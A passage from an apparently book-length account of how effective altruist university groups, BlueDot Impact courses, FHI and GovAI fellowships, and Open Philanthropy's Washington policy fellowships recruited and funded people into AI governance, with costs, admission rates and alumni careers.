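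There were 19 focus groups at the time, because some universities had more than one. The 16 universities were Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia, Penn, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Caltech, Chicago, Georgetown, Swarthmore, Oxford, Cambridge, the London School of Economics and Hong Kong University. The list was sensible if the aim was to influence future governments. CEA was also looking for someone to start a group at Georgetown, in Washington, and had hired a former Harvard Law School organiser to support groups at law schools. The drawback was that the students CEA reached most intensively came mostly from a few highly selective institutions.

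CEA paid organisers through community building grants. The programme cost $1.32 million in 2020 and funded the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups, or about $66,000 each including CEA's own costs. Nine groups received a grant for the first time, including those at Cambridge, Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT, and in New York City. For comparison, CEA spent $200,000 on advice and other support for groups around the world.

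Paid organisers could run far more courses. Stanford's group, which Jeyapragasan led full time on a grant, had 195 people in its introductory fellowships that year, including some from other universities. Two years earlier, one of its main activities had been a discussion group on a single book, but it now had separate programmes on AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Its members also helped set up a summer research programme on existential risk, which received over 250 applications and took 20 people. At Brown, by the organiser's own count, the number of "highly engaged" members rose from none to 37 in a year. CEA acknowledged that other people had helped at Stanford and that its grants were not the only cause of these improvements.

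CEA also tried to measure the groups' effect on members by surveying 145 people from groups that received ten of the larger 2019 grants. It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. Staff estimated how much difference the group had made to each of the 86, rating the effect weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. Fewer people answered than CEA had expected, and the most committed members were probably the most likely to reply. Even so, staff rated the effect moderate or strong for only about one respondent in seven. Some former members did go into AI governance. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* lists one alumnus, Felipe Calero Forero, as a former researcher at GovAI and the RAND Corporation, working on AI policy.

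The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later replaced the grants for university groups with a Campus Specialist programme. CEA said organisers would spend two years or more building up a focus university. It ended the programme in 2022 and, in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, referred organisers who wanted funding to two new fellowships at Open Philanthropy. One of these, the University Organizer Fellowship, paid out about $5.87 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Open Philanthropy. The foundation also gave Jeyapragasan $250,000 to travel between American universities, support effective altruism groups and pay their organisers.

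Open Philanthropy stated its reasons publicly, filing the grant described in *Kuhan Jeyapragasan University Group Organizing* under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. So a first-year student who came to hear about malaria nets was often joining a group whose largest funder mainly hoped to find people to work on AI and pandemics.

### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

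General fellowships left students interested in AI but far from ready to work on it. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group, where newcomers felt lost and experienced members learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a structured syllabus, and Dewi Erwan, whom CEA had just funded as a full-time organiser for the city, ran the course. They called it AGI Safety Fundamentals and borrowed its format from the introductory fellowship.

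The first round of the course, in January 2021, trained ten leaders of AI safety groups to teach later rounds. The second, that summer, accepted 168 of about 260 applicants and had 28 facilitators. Participants met online in groups of about five for seven weeks, and could then do a four-week project. Those interested in governance read a different syllabus for the last three weeks.

About 120 people attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Only 83 participants filled in the feedback form. On average, they rated themselves 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety than before, though they had to recall what they had thought at the start. Since many participants had come from AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists, the course probably did more to support people who were already interested than to convince sceptics. Some participants said it helped to meet others who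 treated the subject as a real concern and not as science fiction.

A separate governance course followed, with its first round planned for January to March 2022. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described eight weeks of readings and discussions and a final project, taking two to four hours a week. The course's organiser argued that there was no good introduction to transformative AI governance that could teach large numbers of people. Until then, newcomers often had to rely on personal contacts, as Brundage had advised in 2017.

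Later in 2022, the team behind the Cambridge courses founded BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit focused on teaching. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact said it wanted more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way". It reopened the governance course in 2023 and invited students, people with technical backgrounds and people already working in policy to apply for the July round, which took about five hours a week for twelve weeks (BlueDot Impact, 2023). It also changed "AGI" to "AI" in the name of its course website.

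The course had close ties to the organisations that hired its graduates. Experts at the University of Cambridge and GovAI helped to design the syllabus, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*. One participant's copy, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, includes Dafoe's research agenda and ends with a week of career guides from BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. It made sense to ask the leading researchers what beginners should read, but it meant that beginners would have learned which questions mattered from the people most likely to assess their job applications.

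BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that 400 people took BlueDot's AI safety course in 2022, and that it trained 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. These totals include biosecurity and technical courses, so they don't show how many people studied governance. By 2026, BlueDot had also raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

The content also seems to have changed as the audience widened. A critic inside the movement complained that BlueDot's summary of AI risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophic risks. The critic had also met graduates of the course who seemed unaware of concerns about existential risk. These are anecdotes, but if they are typical, the later courses were much less likely than the Cambridge reading groups to produce people with identical beliefs.

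### A Columbia organiser's complaint

Banerjee resigned as president of the Columbia group after a year and left the movement. In August 2023, he published his criticism on the EA Forum. He accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem, but objected to the way students came to believe it was.

Every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who were already committed to animal welfare or trained in biology when they joined. He doubted that many had compared the alternatives for themselves, and suspected that they had adopted the view of organisations they trusted, such as 80,000 Hours. Few would admit this, because comparing causes carefully was supposed to be the point of effective altruism.

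Banerjee gave an example from a fellowship he had taught. In the last week, he asked five students to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged these last two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, but did not follow up with the other three. In hindsight, he thought he should have helped the two who had chosen AI safety to examine their reasons.

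The example shows how a group could come to agree without anyone changing their mind. Three of the five students disagreed with the organiser's priorities, and only those three received no further encouragement. If other organisers did the same year after year, the remaining members would mostly be people who cared about AI. Banerjee thought this was happening, and that students who liked the weeks on poverty or animals but rejected longtermism might conclude that the movement had no place for them.

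He also described pressure on those who stayed. People at events praised him for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and rarely asked why. When he began to have doubts, he was expected to justify them. He argued that retreats made this worse because newcomers spent days hearing confident claims in an unfamiliar place, with no time to look up the counterarguments. He also thought organisers were paid far too much. Most organisers he knew came from wealthy families, and the money had not made him work harder.

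This is one person's account, and Banerjee acknowledged that he had written it more aggressively than he intended and knew other groups only through conversations with organisers at selective American universities. He also suspected that he had overestimated the influence of facilitators, since people who became highly engaged usually held similar views already. This weakens the criticism that the groups persuaded students, but not the criticism that they selected like-minded ones.

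Some senior figures agreed with much of this criticism. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he had felt similar social pressure, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. He pointed out that an organiser can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He added that leading researchers were often more uncertain than the general mood suggested. He mainly proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, so that effective altruism could go back to asking an open question.

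Other readers disagreed with him. One had come to AI safety through effective altruist principles and thought that separating AI safety from effective altruism would throw away one of the movement's successes. This reader had also worked on intensive rationality workshops, where the staff were very worried about AI but taught only methods of thinking and didn't tell participants which problem to work on. The reader was alarmed to hear that student retreats were using a similar atmosphere to promote a cause.

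Another commenter defended the emphasis on AI. They argued that it makes sense to recruit more heavily for existential risk because reducing it requires people who care enough to work out for themselves what needs doing, whereas a charity can pay almost anyone to hand out bed nets. Someone replied that this could be self-fulfilling, because a group that recruits mostly for existential risk will fill up with people who prioritise it, whether or not they are right.

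Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, said the team had been following these problems for some time. Its most common reason for turning down requests for support was that organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments. Staff tested applicants with counterarguments, though she admitted that some got through. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions, but wanted students to have other communities to return to. CEA had made its stipends opt-in, paid the last part only after organisers finished the required work, and was considering ending the stipends.

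These reforms dealt more with organisers' knowledge and pay than with what happened to students like the other three Banerjee mentioned. He had suggested a writing course in which members would work out their own ranking of causes. That would have addressed the complaint more directly, because students who wrote down their reasons for prioritising AI could at least see how many they had taken from other people.

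### Separate AI safety groups

By 2025, AI safety groups were displacing effective altruism groups on many campuses, which was close to what MacAskill had proposed. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in Penn's student magazine *34th Street*, reported that by 2024 the organisers of Penn's effective altruism club had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". When Hazem Hassan arrived at Penn, he joined the club's online workspace and found nobody there. He revived the club, and was himself considering a career in AI safety. The magazine also interviewed Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the Toronto group, who quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental" to the movement's recruitment.

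The new groups kept the format of the introductory fellowship but dropped most of the moral philosophy. In spring 2026, students in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) met weekly for eight weeks to discuss progress in AI, evidence of misalignment, technical safety and AI policy. Columbia's AI safety club, CAIAC, offered an eight-week reading group with free dinners in its *Technical Fellowship*, and recommended a separate policy fellowship to people interested in governance. The policy fellowship at AISST, Harvard's student group, began with the basics of neural networks and a paper on AI and national security. In Cambridge, England, CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* was open to civil servants and students of international relations as well as programmers.

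Students, like viewers of 80,000 Hours' AI videos, could now come to AI governance without reading about malaria nets, factory farms or future generations. This did not make them more likely to ask whether AI was the right problem to work on, because the club they had joined assumed it was, though its name at least made that assumption clear.

Effective altruism groups and AI safety groups still overlapped in their people and funding. Jeyapragasan had set up AI safety programmes at MIT and Harvard. At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy handed all its funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) but continued to fund AI safety groups itself. It stopped paying stipends to undergraduates who ran those groups part time, though it still covered expenses and paid graduate students and full-time staff. According to CEA (2024), Open Philanthropy said it had not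 changed its mind about the value of student groups.

AI safety organisers also developed their own support network. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports on OASIS 3.0, a workshop where about 15 organisers voted on 21 claims about how to run a group and debated the most controversial ones.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stopped singling out certain universities in 2022 but later returned to them. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* set a target of at least ten exceptional groups at top universities by June 2027. CEA's general support programme had worked with 189 organisers in 34 countries in 2024. Students without a local group could still take the introductory course online, and CEA ran a round of it in July and August 2026.

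## Research fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI

A student could finish a reading course on AI risk without doing any research or meeting anyone who might offer them a job. Research fellowships gave newcomers money, a desk and a supervisor for a few months or years. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began its Research Scholars Programme in 2018. FHI's governance group, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), started a three-month fellowship a year later.

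### Two years at the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI set up the Research Scholars Programme because so many of its job applicants seemed too narrow. According to Sandberg, Owen Cotton-Barratt led the programme. Scholars learned "macrostrategy", the institute's term for working out which present actions matter most for the long-term future.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Four times a year they could join a six-week project cycle to work on one research question with a supervisor. In the second year they chose a larger project lasting three to six months. A personal adviser met each scholar every fortnight, and scholars picked their own advisory boards to review their progress every quarter.

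Scholars had to do some research, but they could also advise a government, run a workshop or start an organisation, as long as they chose the work by thinking about its long-term consequences first. They did not have to specialise or carry out the projects they had proposed in their applications.

The posts were salaried jobs. In an early advertisement, *Senior Research Scholar*, the Future of Humanity Institute offered £32,236 to £36,609 a year on a 24-month contract, with help getting a visa. Junior scholars' salaries depended on their experience.

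FHI expected scholars to gain more from the people around them than from the formal programme. Once the pandemic allowed, scholars were to have lunch every day in an office that FHI shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and two research organisations, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation. A scholar who arrived knowing little about effective altruism would soon have learned about it.

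### What the institute looked for

Senior scholars needed a master's degree in a technical subject, which FHI defined loosely to include political science and analytic philosophy. They also needed an interest in "impact-driven research and open-mindedness about how to pursue it". Deep familiarity with the institute's concerns was desirable but not essential. FHI did not ask candidates in the advertisement to accept longtermism, but the job was to develop research questions about existential risk and AI strategy. The background section also included the argument that even a slight reduction in existential risk may have very high expected value, which would probably have deterred anyone who found that argument absurd.

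In 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute advertised about eight salaried places for a second cohort of scholars. It wanted curious, conscientious people who would "pay attention to scope and long-term impact". "Scope" is effective altruist shorthand for caring more about a problem when it affects more people. In its longer description of the programme, the institute said that long-term outcomes were central to macrostrategy, so an intuitive feel for them would help both the scholar and the rest of the cohort.

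So FHI preferred people who already thought in a longtermist way, though it did not require them to accept longtermism as a doctrine. Students who had taken an introductory fellowship had spent weeks practising this way of thinking, which would have given them an advantage. The criteria did not mention when transformative AI might arrive or how dangerous it might be, and a biologist with no opinion on either could apply.

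The application tested independent thinking. Candidates wrote 1,000 to 1,500 words listing questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then described two of the projects, including their biggest worries about each. Those who got through did a trial task, which took two to four hours in the early round, and had an interview.

FHI also paid for doctorates. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* announced up to eight scholarships for students starting in 2019, with full funding, office space and a chance to join the Research Scholars Programme. The research had to address crucial questions for improving humanity's long-term prospects, so applicants needed a longtermist topic, whatever their private views.

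### Where the first scholars went

Ten research scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute in autumn 2020. The institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of them, and the other two preferred to keep theirs private.

| Scholar | Next step |
|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with a part-time master's in security studies |
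| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new institute for ethics in AI |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while finishing a doctorate |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a doctoral place at Oxford in autonomous machines, with an FHI affiliation |
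| Ozzie Gooen | Head of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, with a $200,000 grant |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics |

Only Acharya and Prunkl clearly went into AI governance, and Prunkl's post was in AI ethics, a field where many people had no connection to effective altruism. Van Merwijk and Bajgar went into technical work on AI. Four of the eight kept a job or a formal affiliation at FHI. In this small sample, the programme supplied people to FHI and the wider longtermist research community, and a modest share of them went into AI governance.

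Some scholars also challenged ideas that were common around them. Brundage had used the division between near-term and long-term AI policy in 2017 to steer readers towards long-term work, and Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, proposed replacing it. Carla Zoe Cremer, whose warning that effective altruists were becoming too alike appeared on student reading lists, wrote with Whittlestone about early warning signs that could support democratic governance of AI. FHI listed both papers among the scholars' work it was proud of. These two critics show that a scholar could be admitted and disagree, but not that the programme welcomed dissent in general.

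### The governance group grows and leaves Oxford

GovAI was still tiny when the scholars programme began. At the end of 2018, it had five full-time researchers and had just started calling itself a "Center", partly to signal that it meant to grow. Its members gave six talks at EA Global conferences that year. Open Philanthropy had supported Allan Dafoe's work at Yale and continued to support it at Oxford, for which Good Ventures records a gift of £323,646. The group also had money from outside effective altruism, including from the Leverhulme Trust.

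GovAI launched its fellowship in 2019. More than 250 people applied, and five came that summer. The core team had only seven researchers at the time, so the fellows greatly increased the number of people working there.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and took CEA as its fiscal sponsor, so it did not have to set up its own legal and financial structure. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, became acting director, and Dafoe became president. GovAI raised $3.8 million for the following years and said the move gave it more freedom in hiring, fundraising and designing programmes. In its report for 2025, GovAI called that year its first full year as an independent organisation, so it probably became a separate legal entity during 2024.

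When GovAI left the university, it moved from one effective altruist institution into the care of another. Its new advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Toby Ord of FHI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner of CSET, and Tasha McCauley. The members were knowledgeable, but at least three of the five worked for GovAI, its former host or its main funder.

FHI did not recover from the restrictions that its governance team had left to avoid. In 2020, the year FHI advertised for a second cohort of scholars, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had given in 2018 remained unspent. According to Sandberg, the institute lost its lead researchers and a promising, diverse group of junior ones because of the freeze. An FHI administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing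 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into the right account. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg, who worked at the institute almost from the start, blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though the faculty might give a different account. The result for recruitment was that the general two-year programme disappeared while the specialised three-month one expanded.

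### How the three-month fellowship works

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* describes the early fellowship in one sentence, as a three-month visit to do research on the governance of advanced AI. The format was more elaborate by the time of GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*. Fellows spent the first week or two exploring topics, then settled on a proposal with advice from their mentors and Garfinkel. Each fellow had a primary mentor from the GovAI team and was introduced to other people with similar interests, usually from the centre's network of affiliates and alumni.

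Fellows then worked on one project, which could become a report, a journal article or a blog post. They also attended seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts, and meetings where researchers discussed unfinished work. Staff talked to them about possible next jobs. The 2024 fellows received £9,000, travel money and weekday lunches in Oxford. By the time of GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, the stipend had risen to £11,000 and the fellowship had moved to London.

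For summer 2023, GovAI advertised on the EA Forum for early-career researchers who wanted to work on "studying or shaping the long-term implications of advanced AI". It had four selection criteria:

- Quality of work meant clear, insightful and even-handed research.
- Relevant expertise could take many forms, and there was no strict degree requirement.
- Judgement meant the ability to choose between research directions and to see which were feasible.
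- Team fit included openness to feedback, honesty about uncertainty and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance".

Applicants sent in written material, and the best of them did a paid test from home and then had an interview.

The call did not mention longtermism, and agreement with it was not a criterion. An interest in the long-term implications of AI is a much weaker commitment, since a labour economist might want to know how AI will affect wages by 2050 without thinking that future generations matter more than everyone alive today. But GovAI did ask for a career commitment, so someone who wanted to spend three months deciding whether to make a career of the subject would have been a less obvious fit than someone who had already decided to.

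GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* later replaced "long-term implications" with "lasting implications", and the programme was open to established professionals as well as people starting out. GovAI did not explain the new wording. It may have wanted to sound less like an effective altruist organisation, or to reach people who would never have thought of their interest in AI as long-term. The official criteria for judging applicants hardly changed.

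### Early members and their later jobs

GovAI did not name its five 2019 fellows in that year's report, so its early researchers and affiliates are easier to trace. Two of the nine people in Sandberg's photograph from the programme's 2017 launch, Carrick Flynn and Roxanne Heston, had moved to CSET by 2020. Garfinkel now runs GovAI. Jade Leung managed projects for the group and in 2019 finished an Oxford doctorate on who would govern AI. By November 2025 she was both the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

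Others joined companies. In its report for 2020, GovAI listed Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI and Peter Cihon at the software company GitHub. O'Keefe was the Harvard law student whom 80,000 Hours had introduced to AI policy researchers in 2017. At GovAI, O'Keefe led a paper on the "windfall clause", a proposal that AI developers commit in advance to share extremely large profits with the public. Remco Zwetsloot, who had joined as a doctoral scholar, worked on the AI workforce at CSET.

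The group hired Markus Anderljung as a project manager in 2018, and he later led its policy work. In 2025 he was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations.

These careers show how quickly a few people from one small group reached influential posts, but not how much the group contributed to their success. Brundage was already well established in the field, and Leung's doctorate would have been valuable to a government wherever she wrote it. GovAI also had good reason to keep track of colleagues who did well, and people who tried AI governance for a summer and then returned to corporate law are much harder to find in its reports.

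GovAI has since reported that about 60% of all its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. If the 2025 fellows do as well, they will add nearly 50 people to the field, about half the number that Wiblin thought were working on all risks from advanced AI in 2017.

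A rate of 60% is high for a three-month programme, but GovAI chose these people from thousands of applicants partly because they were seriously interested in such a career, and many would have entered the field without it. A fair test would compare them with applicants who just missed a place. A wider dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni also gives some idea of where people go after similar programmes.

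### What the admission rate shows

The fellowship grew very fast in 2025. GovAI added its first Washington cohort to the two in London, and applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. The main text of the annual report gives a total of 81 fellows, up 125% on the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. But the director's note in the same report gives a total of 74 people in the full-time three-month programme.

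| Year | Applications | Fellows | Approximate admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (summer) | Over 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 or 74 | 0.4 to 0.5% |

These rates are rough because some people probably applied more than once, and some who applied in 2025 were hoping to start in January 2026. The discrepancy between 81 and 74 makes little difference, since either way GovAI admitted fewer than one applicant in 200.

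GovAI received more applications in 2025 than there were people at local effective altruism groups' events in 2020. An applicant pool of this size is evidence of wider interest, since it is unlikely that most applications came from people already in the movement.

The admission rate is much less useful for working out who got in. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of the 18,000 applicants had come through effective altruism groups and that they took 40 of the 81 places. Their chance of success would have been 4.4%, against 0.24% for everybody else, but the overall rate would be the same. Even a gap that large would not prove favouritism, because people who had spent two years in AI reading groups might well write better proposals. To find out whether a programme open to anyone still admitted mostly people with the same background, one would need to know how applicants and fellows first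 heard of the field, and preferably what they believed when they applied.

The low rate also gave staff a great deal of choice. They might have struggled to find five people with the right skills among 250 applicants, but with 18,000 they could probably have filled every place several times over with able people. Small differences in their preferences could therefore have had a large effect on the final list.

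### Do fellows inherit their supervisors' interests?

A fellowship of this kind can reproduce the interests of its staff without anyone intending it. Staff assess whether applicants can choose well between research directions, and an applicant who thinks the staff are working on the wrong problems may seem to have poor judgement. Fellows choose their own topics, but they do so in their first fortnight with a supervisor's advice, and it's natural to pick something the supervisor knows about. Staff and alumni then introduce them to possible employers. Some fellows become researchers at the centre or supervisors in its network, and help the next cohort choose topics.

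Much the same is true of a doctorate, and most people would want a supervisor who knows their subject. The objection had more force in 2019, when the core team had seven people and sat inside an institute devoted to humanity's long-term future. GovAI's annual report for that year thanked FHI for its "truly long-term perspective". A newcomer who wanted to study the governance of advanced AI but thought that outlook misguided had few other places to go.

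Garfinkel himself provided some evidence of a common outlook. Writing about 2021, he described the people in AI governance as largely united by a genuine wish to do good and a belief that the century's most important challenges would probably be closely connected to AI. Most fields attract people who think their subject matters, so this is not damning. But the belief he described is stronger than thinking AI is worth studying, and it is close to the movement's own reasoning about where to work.

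Garfinkel was also one of the field's internal critics. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that the classic arguments for catastrophic AI accidents often depended on vague concepts and toy thought experiments, and might not be strong evidence. He still thought working on AI safety or governance was very valuable. He became GovAI's director soon afterwards, so people there could evidently question the main argument for the field without damaging their careers. They were less likely to conclude that the field itself was a mistake, because people who thought so had little reason to apply or stay.

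The range of topics has grown along with the staff. In 2025, GovAI's 17 researchers studied AI's effect on jobs and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, as well as bioterrorism and the safety policies of AI companies. If supervisors were shaping fellows to think like them, they did not fully succeed, since earlier fellows had gone to the AI Now Institute, which is best known for criticising the technology industry's power and present-day harms, as well as to OpenAI.

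### Attempts to widen the intake

GovAI has tried to make the fellowship easier to enter. It accepts applications from any country, sponsors visas and has no degree requirement, though it expects the strongest candidates to have relevant graduate study or experience. In 2023 and 2024 it especially encouraged women, gender minorities and people of colour to apply, and in 2025 it piloted a mentorship programme for women interested in the field. By the winter 2026 call it had replaced the targeted encouragement with a general welcome to all candidates regardless of race, gender or other characteristics.

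GovAI runs a twelve-week, part-time remote policy course for people who can't leave a job or a degree for three months. Sixteen people completed it in 2025. GovAI planned two rounds for 2026, one for congressional staff, executive-branch staff and think-tank researchers in the United States. It also expected to host about 100 fellows across its full-time programmes that year.

GovAI also began to recruit for jobs other than research, trying out an Applied Track in summer 2026 for people with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, these fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or a partner, and partners in summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* still lets researchers choose their own project and welcomes experienced people from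 neighbouring fields.

Experienced recruits may do the most to broaden the range of opinion in the field. A civil servant with fifteen years in trade policy is more likely than a new graduate to have firm views about how governments behave, and less likely to depend on a supervisor for a first job. The other changes mainly widen the range of countries, professions and skills, and people who differ in all of these can still agree about which problems matter. Applied Track fellows work on questions that others choose, so they have less influence over the agenda than research fellows do.

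GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after the programme, and plans to use it to improve outreach, selection and career support. If the database also recorded how each fellow first came across AI governance, GovAI could check whether its newer recruits arrive by different routes.

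## Policy fellowships in Washington paid for by Open Philanthropy

Policy fellowships placed people who knew about AI or biotechnology in Washington government offices and think tanks, while an outside body paid their salaries. By 2019, 80,000 Hours was urging readers to pursue careers in the US government, but a computer scientist with no political contacts had few ways to get such a job. Remco Zwetsloot, the former GovAI scholar, saw the problem as an employer when he helped to launch CSET, the think tank at Georgetown, and recruited its staff.

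In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled that many applicants understood the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical applicants but found very few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, which was CSET's main funder and already knew him, agreed to try out a fellowship. He had no nonprofit of his own, so the foundation housed the project while he ran it.

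### From application to desk

Open Philanthropy advertised its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, with a deadline of 15 September and placements from 2022. Applicants sent a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation of up to 200 words. Think tank applicants also sent a writing sample. Applicants didn't need policy experience, and Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have none. All applicants had to have the right to work in the United States, and those without citizenship might be ineligible for posts that required a security clearance.

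Successful applicants trained for eight weeks, from January to March 2022. They spent about seven hours a week on readings, talks and exercises, which they could fit around a job or degree, and met for one weekend in Washington. They practised writing and analysis for policymakers, learned how the relevant institutions worked, and began to identify offices that might suit them.

Applicants then had two months to find a host. Programme staff discussed options with each applicant, introduced them to current and former staff at the places they liked, commented on their writing samples and coached them for interviews. Once an applicant had a shortlist, programme staff put them in touch with the hiring managers. The host decided whether to accept them, and anyone who failed to find a place left the programme. Those bound for Congress had a faster schedule, with three weeks of full-time training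 in Washington alongside a partner organisation and three weeks to find an office. They received pay from the first day of training.

The fellows worked full time for their hosts. Junior fellows at think tanks served for six months and the others for a year, and fellows could renew for a second term. Open Philanthropy paid some of them directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required. Lazzaro explained in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in federal agencies, so a senator's office could have a full-time specialist without paying the salary itself.

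### Research posts and government posts

Two of the programme's three tracks placed fellows in government. Executive branch fellows worked in federal departments, where they wrote policy documents, briefed officials and helped to coordinate agencies. Congressional fellows joined the staff of a member or a committee and helped to draft bills, prepare hearings and build coalitions. Open Philanthropy wanted people with several years of professional experience for both tracks.

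The think tank track supplied researchers and was the only one open to new graduates. Junior fellows assisted on existing projects, wrote short pieces and organised events, while more experienced fellows could lead research and brief policymakers. People could later move from research into government. In 2023 Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that a fellow could spend one year at a think tank and one in Congress or the executive branch, in either order.

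Open Philanthropy published the names, hosts and backgrounds of its first class of 15 in 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

| Track | AI | Biosecurity | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 7 | 3 | Brookings (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSET, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Center for Democracy and Technology, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
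| Executive branch | 1 | 2 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Department of Defense, Department of Health and Human Services |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | Senator Martin Heinrich, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |

Two-thirds of the first class went to think tanks, including all four junior fellows. For young graduates, the fellowship mostly led to more research, though at institutions much closer to government than the Future of Humanity Institute had been.

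Of the 15 fellows, three list earlier jobs in their biographies at research groups concerned with existential or other very long-term risks. Di Cooke had been a research fellow at GovAI and worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jassi Pannu had held a position at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hadrien Pouget had done machine learning research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The other 12 fellows list no such job. They include Max Katz, an astrophysicist from the chipmaker Nvidia who went to Heinrich's office, and Lisa Einstein, who had taken two master's degrees at Stanford, taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and danced professionally.

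Three is a minimum, because people rarely mention a student reading group or a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser in a professional biography. But several fellows had worked on the present harms that long-term researchers tended to rank lower. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias and AI at the Census Bureau and organised for Data for Black Lives. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in public technology. Julia Pan had researched AI ethics at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked as a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission.

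### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

After one round, Zwetsloot turned the project into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, or a little under $200,000 for each of the 15 fellows if the money covered nothing else. Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon launch grants. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year, and by late 2023 it had other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

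Horizon still got much of its money from the same source. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* adds up the grants in US tax filings for 2022 to 2024 and finds $30.1 million from 11 funders. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this (39%) in a single grant recorded for 2023. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $6.5 million. Both pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show who initiated those grants. Cause IQ puts Horizon's 2023 income from grants and contributions at only $3.9 million, so the Good Ventures money probably appears in another year's accounts.

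Open Philanthropy also funded some of the institutions connected to the fellowship. It had been the main funder of CSET, where Zwetsloot worked before running the programme and where Jackson was a fellow. Its other grantees included the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger research organisation that also hosts Horizon fellows. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, became RAND's chief executive and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy could therefore pay for a fellow's training and salary while also funding the think tank where the fellow worked.

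These connections helped the fellowship start well, because a new programme needs hosts that trust it and CSET already knew Zwetsloot. They also meant that a fellow at CSET or RAND might spend two years in Washington working only for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. But most hosts in the first class were established institutions with many other sources of money, and a fellow at Brookings or in the Department of Defense had colleagues from many different backgrounds.

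### Politico's investigation

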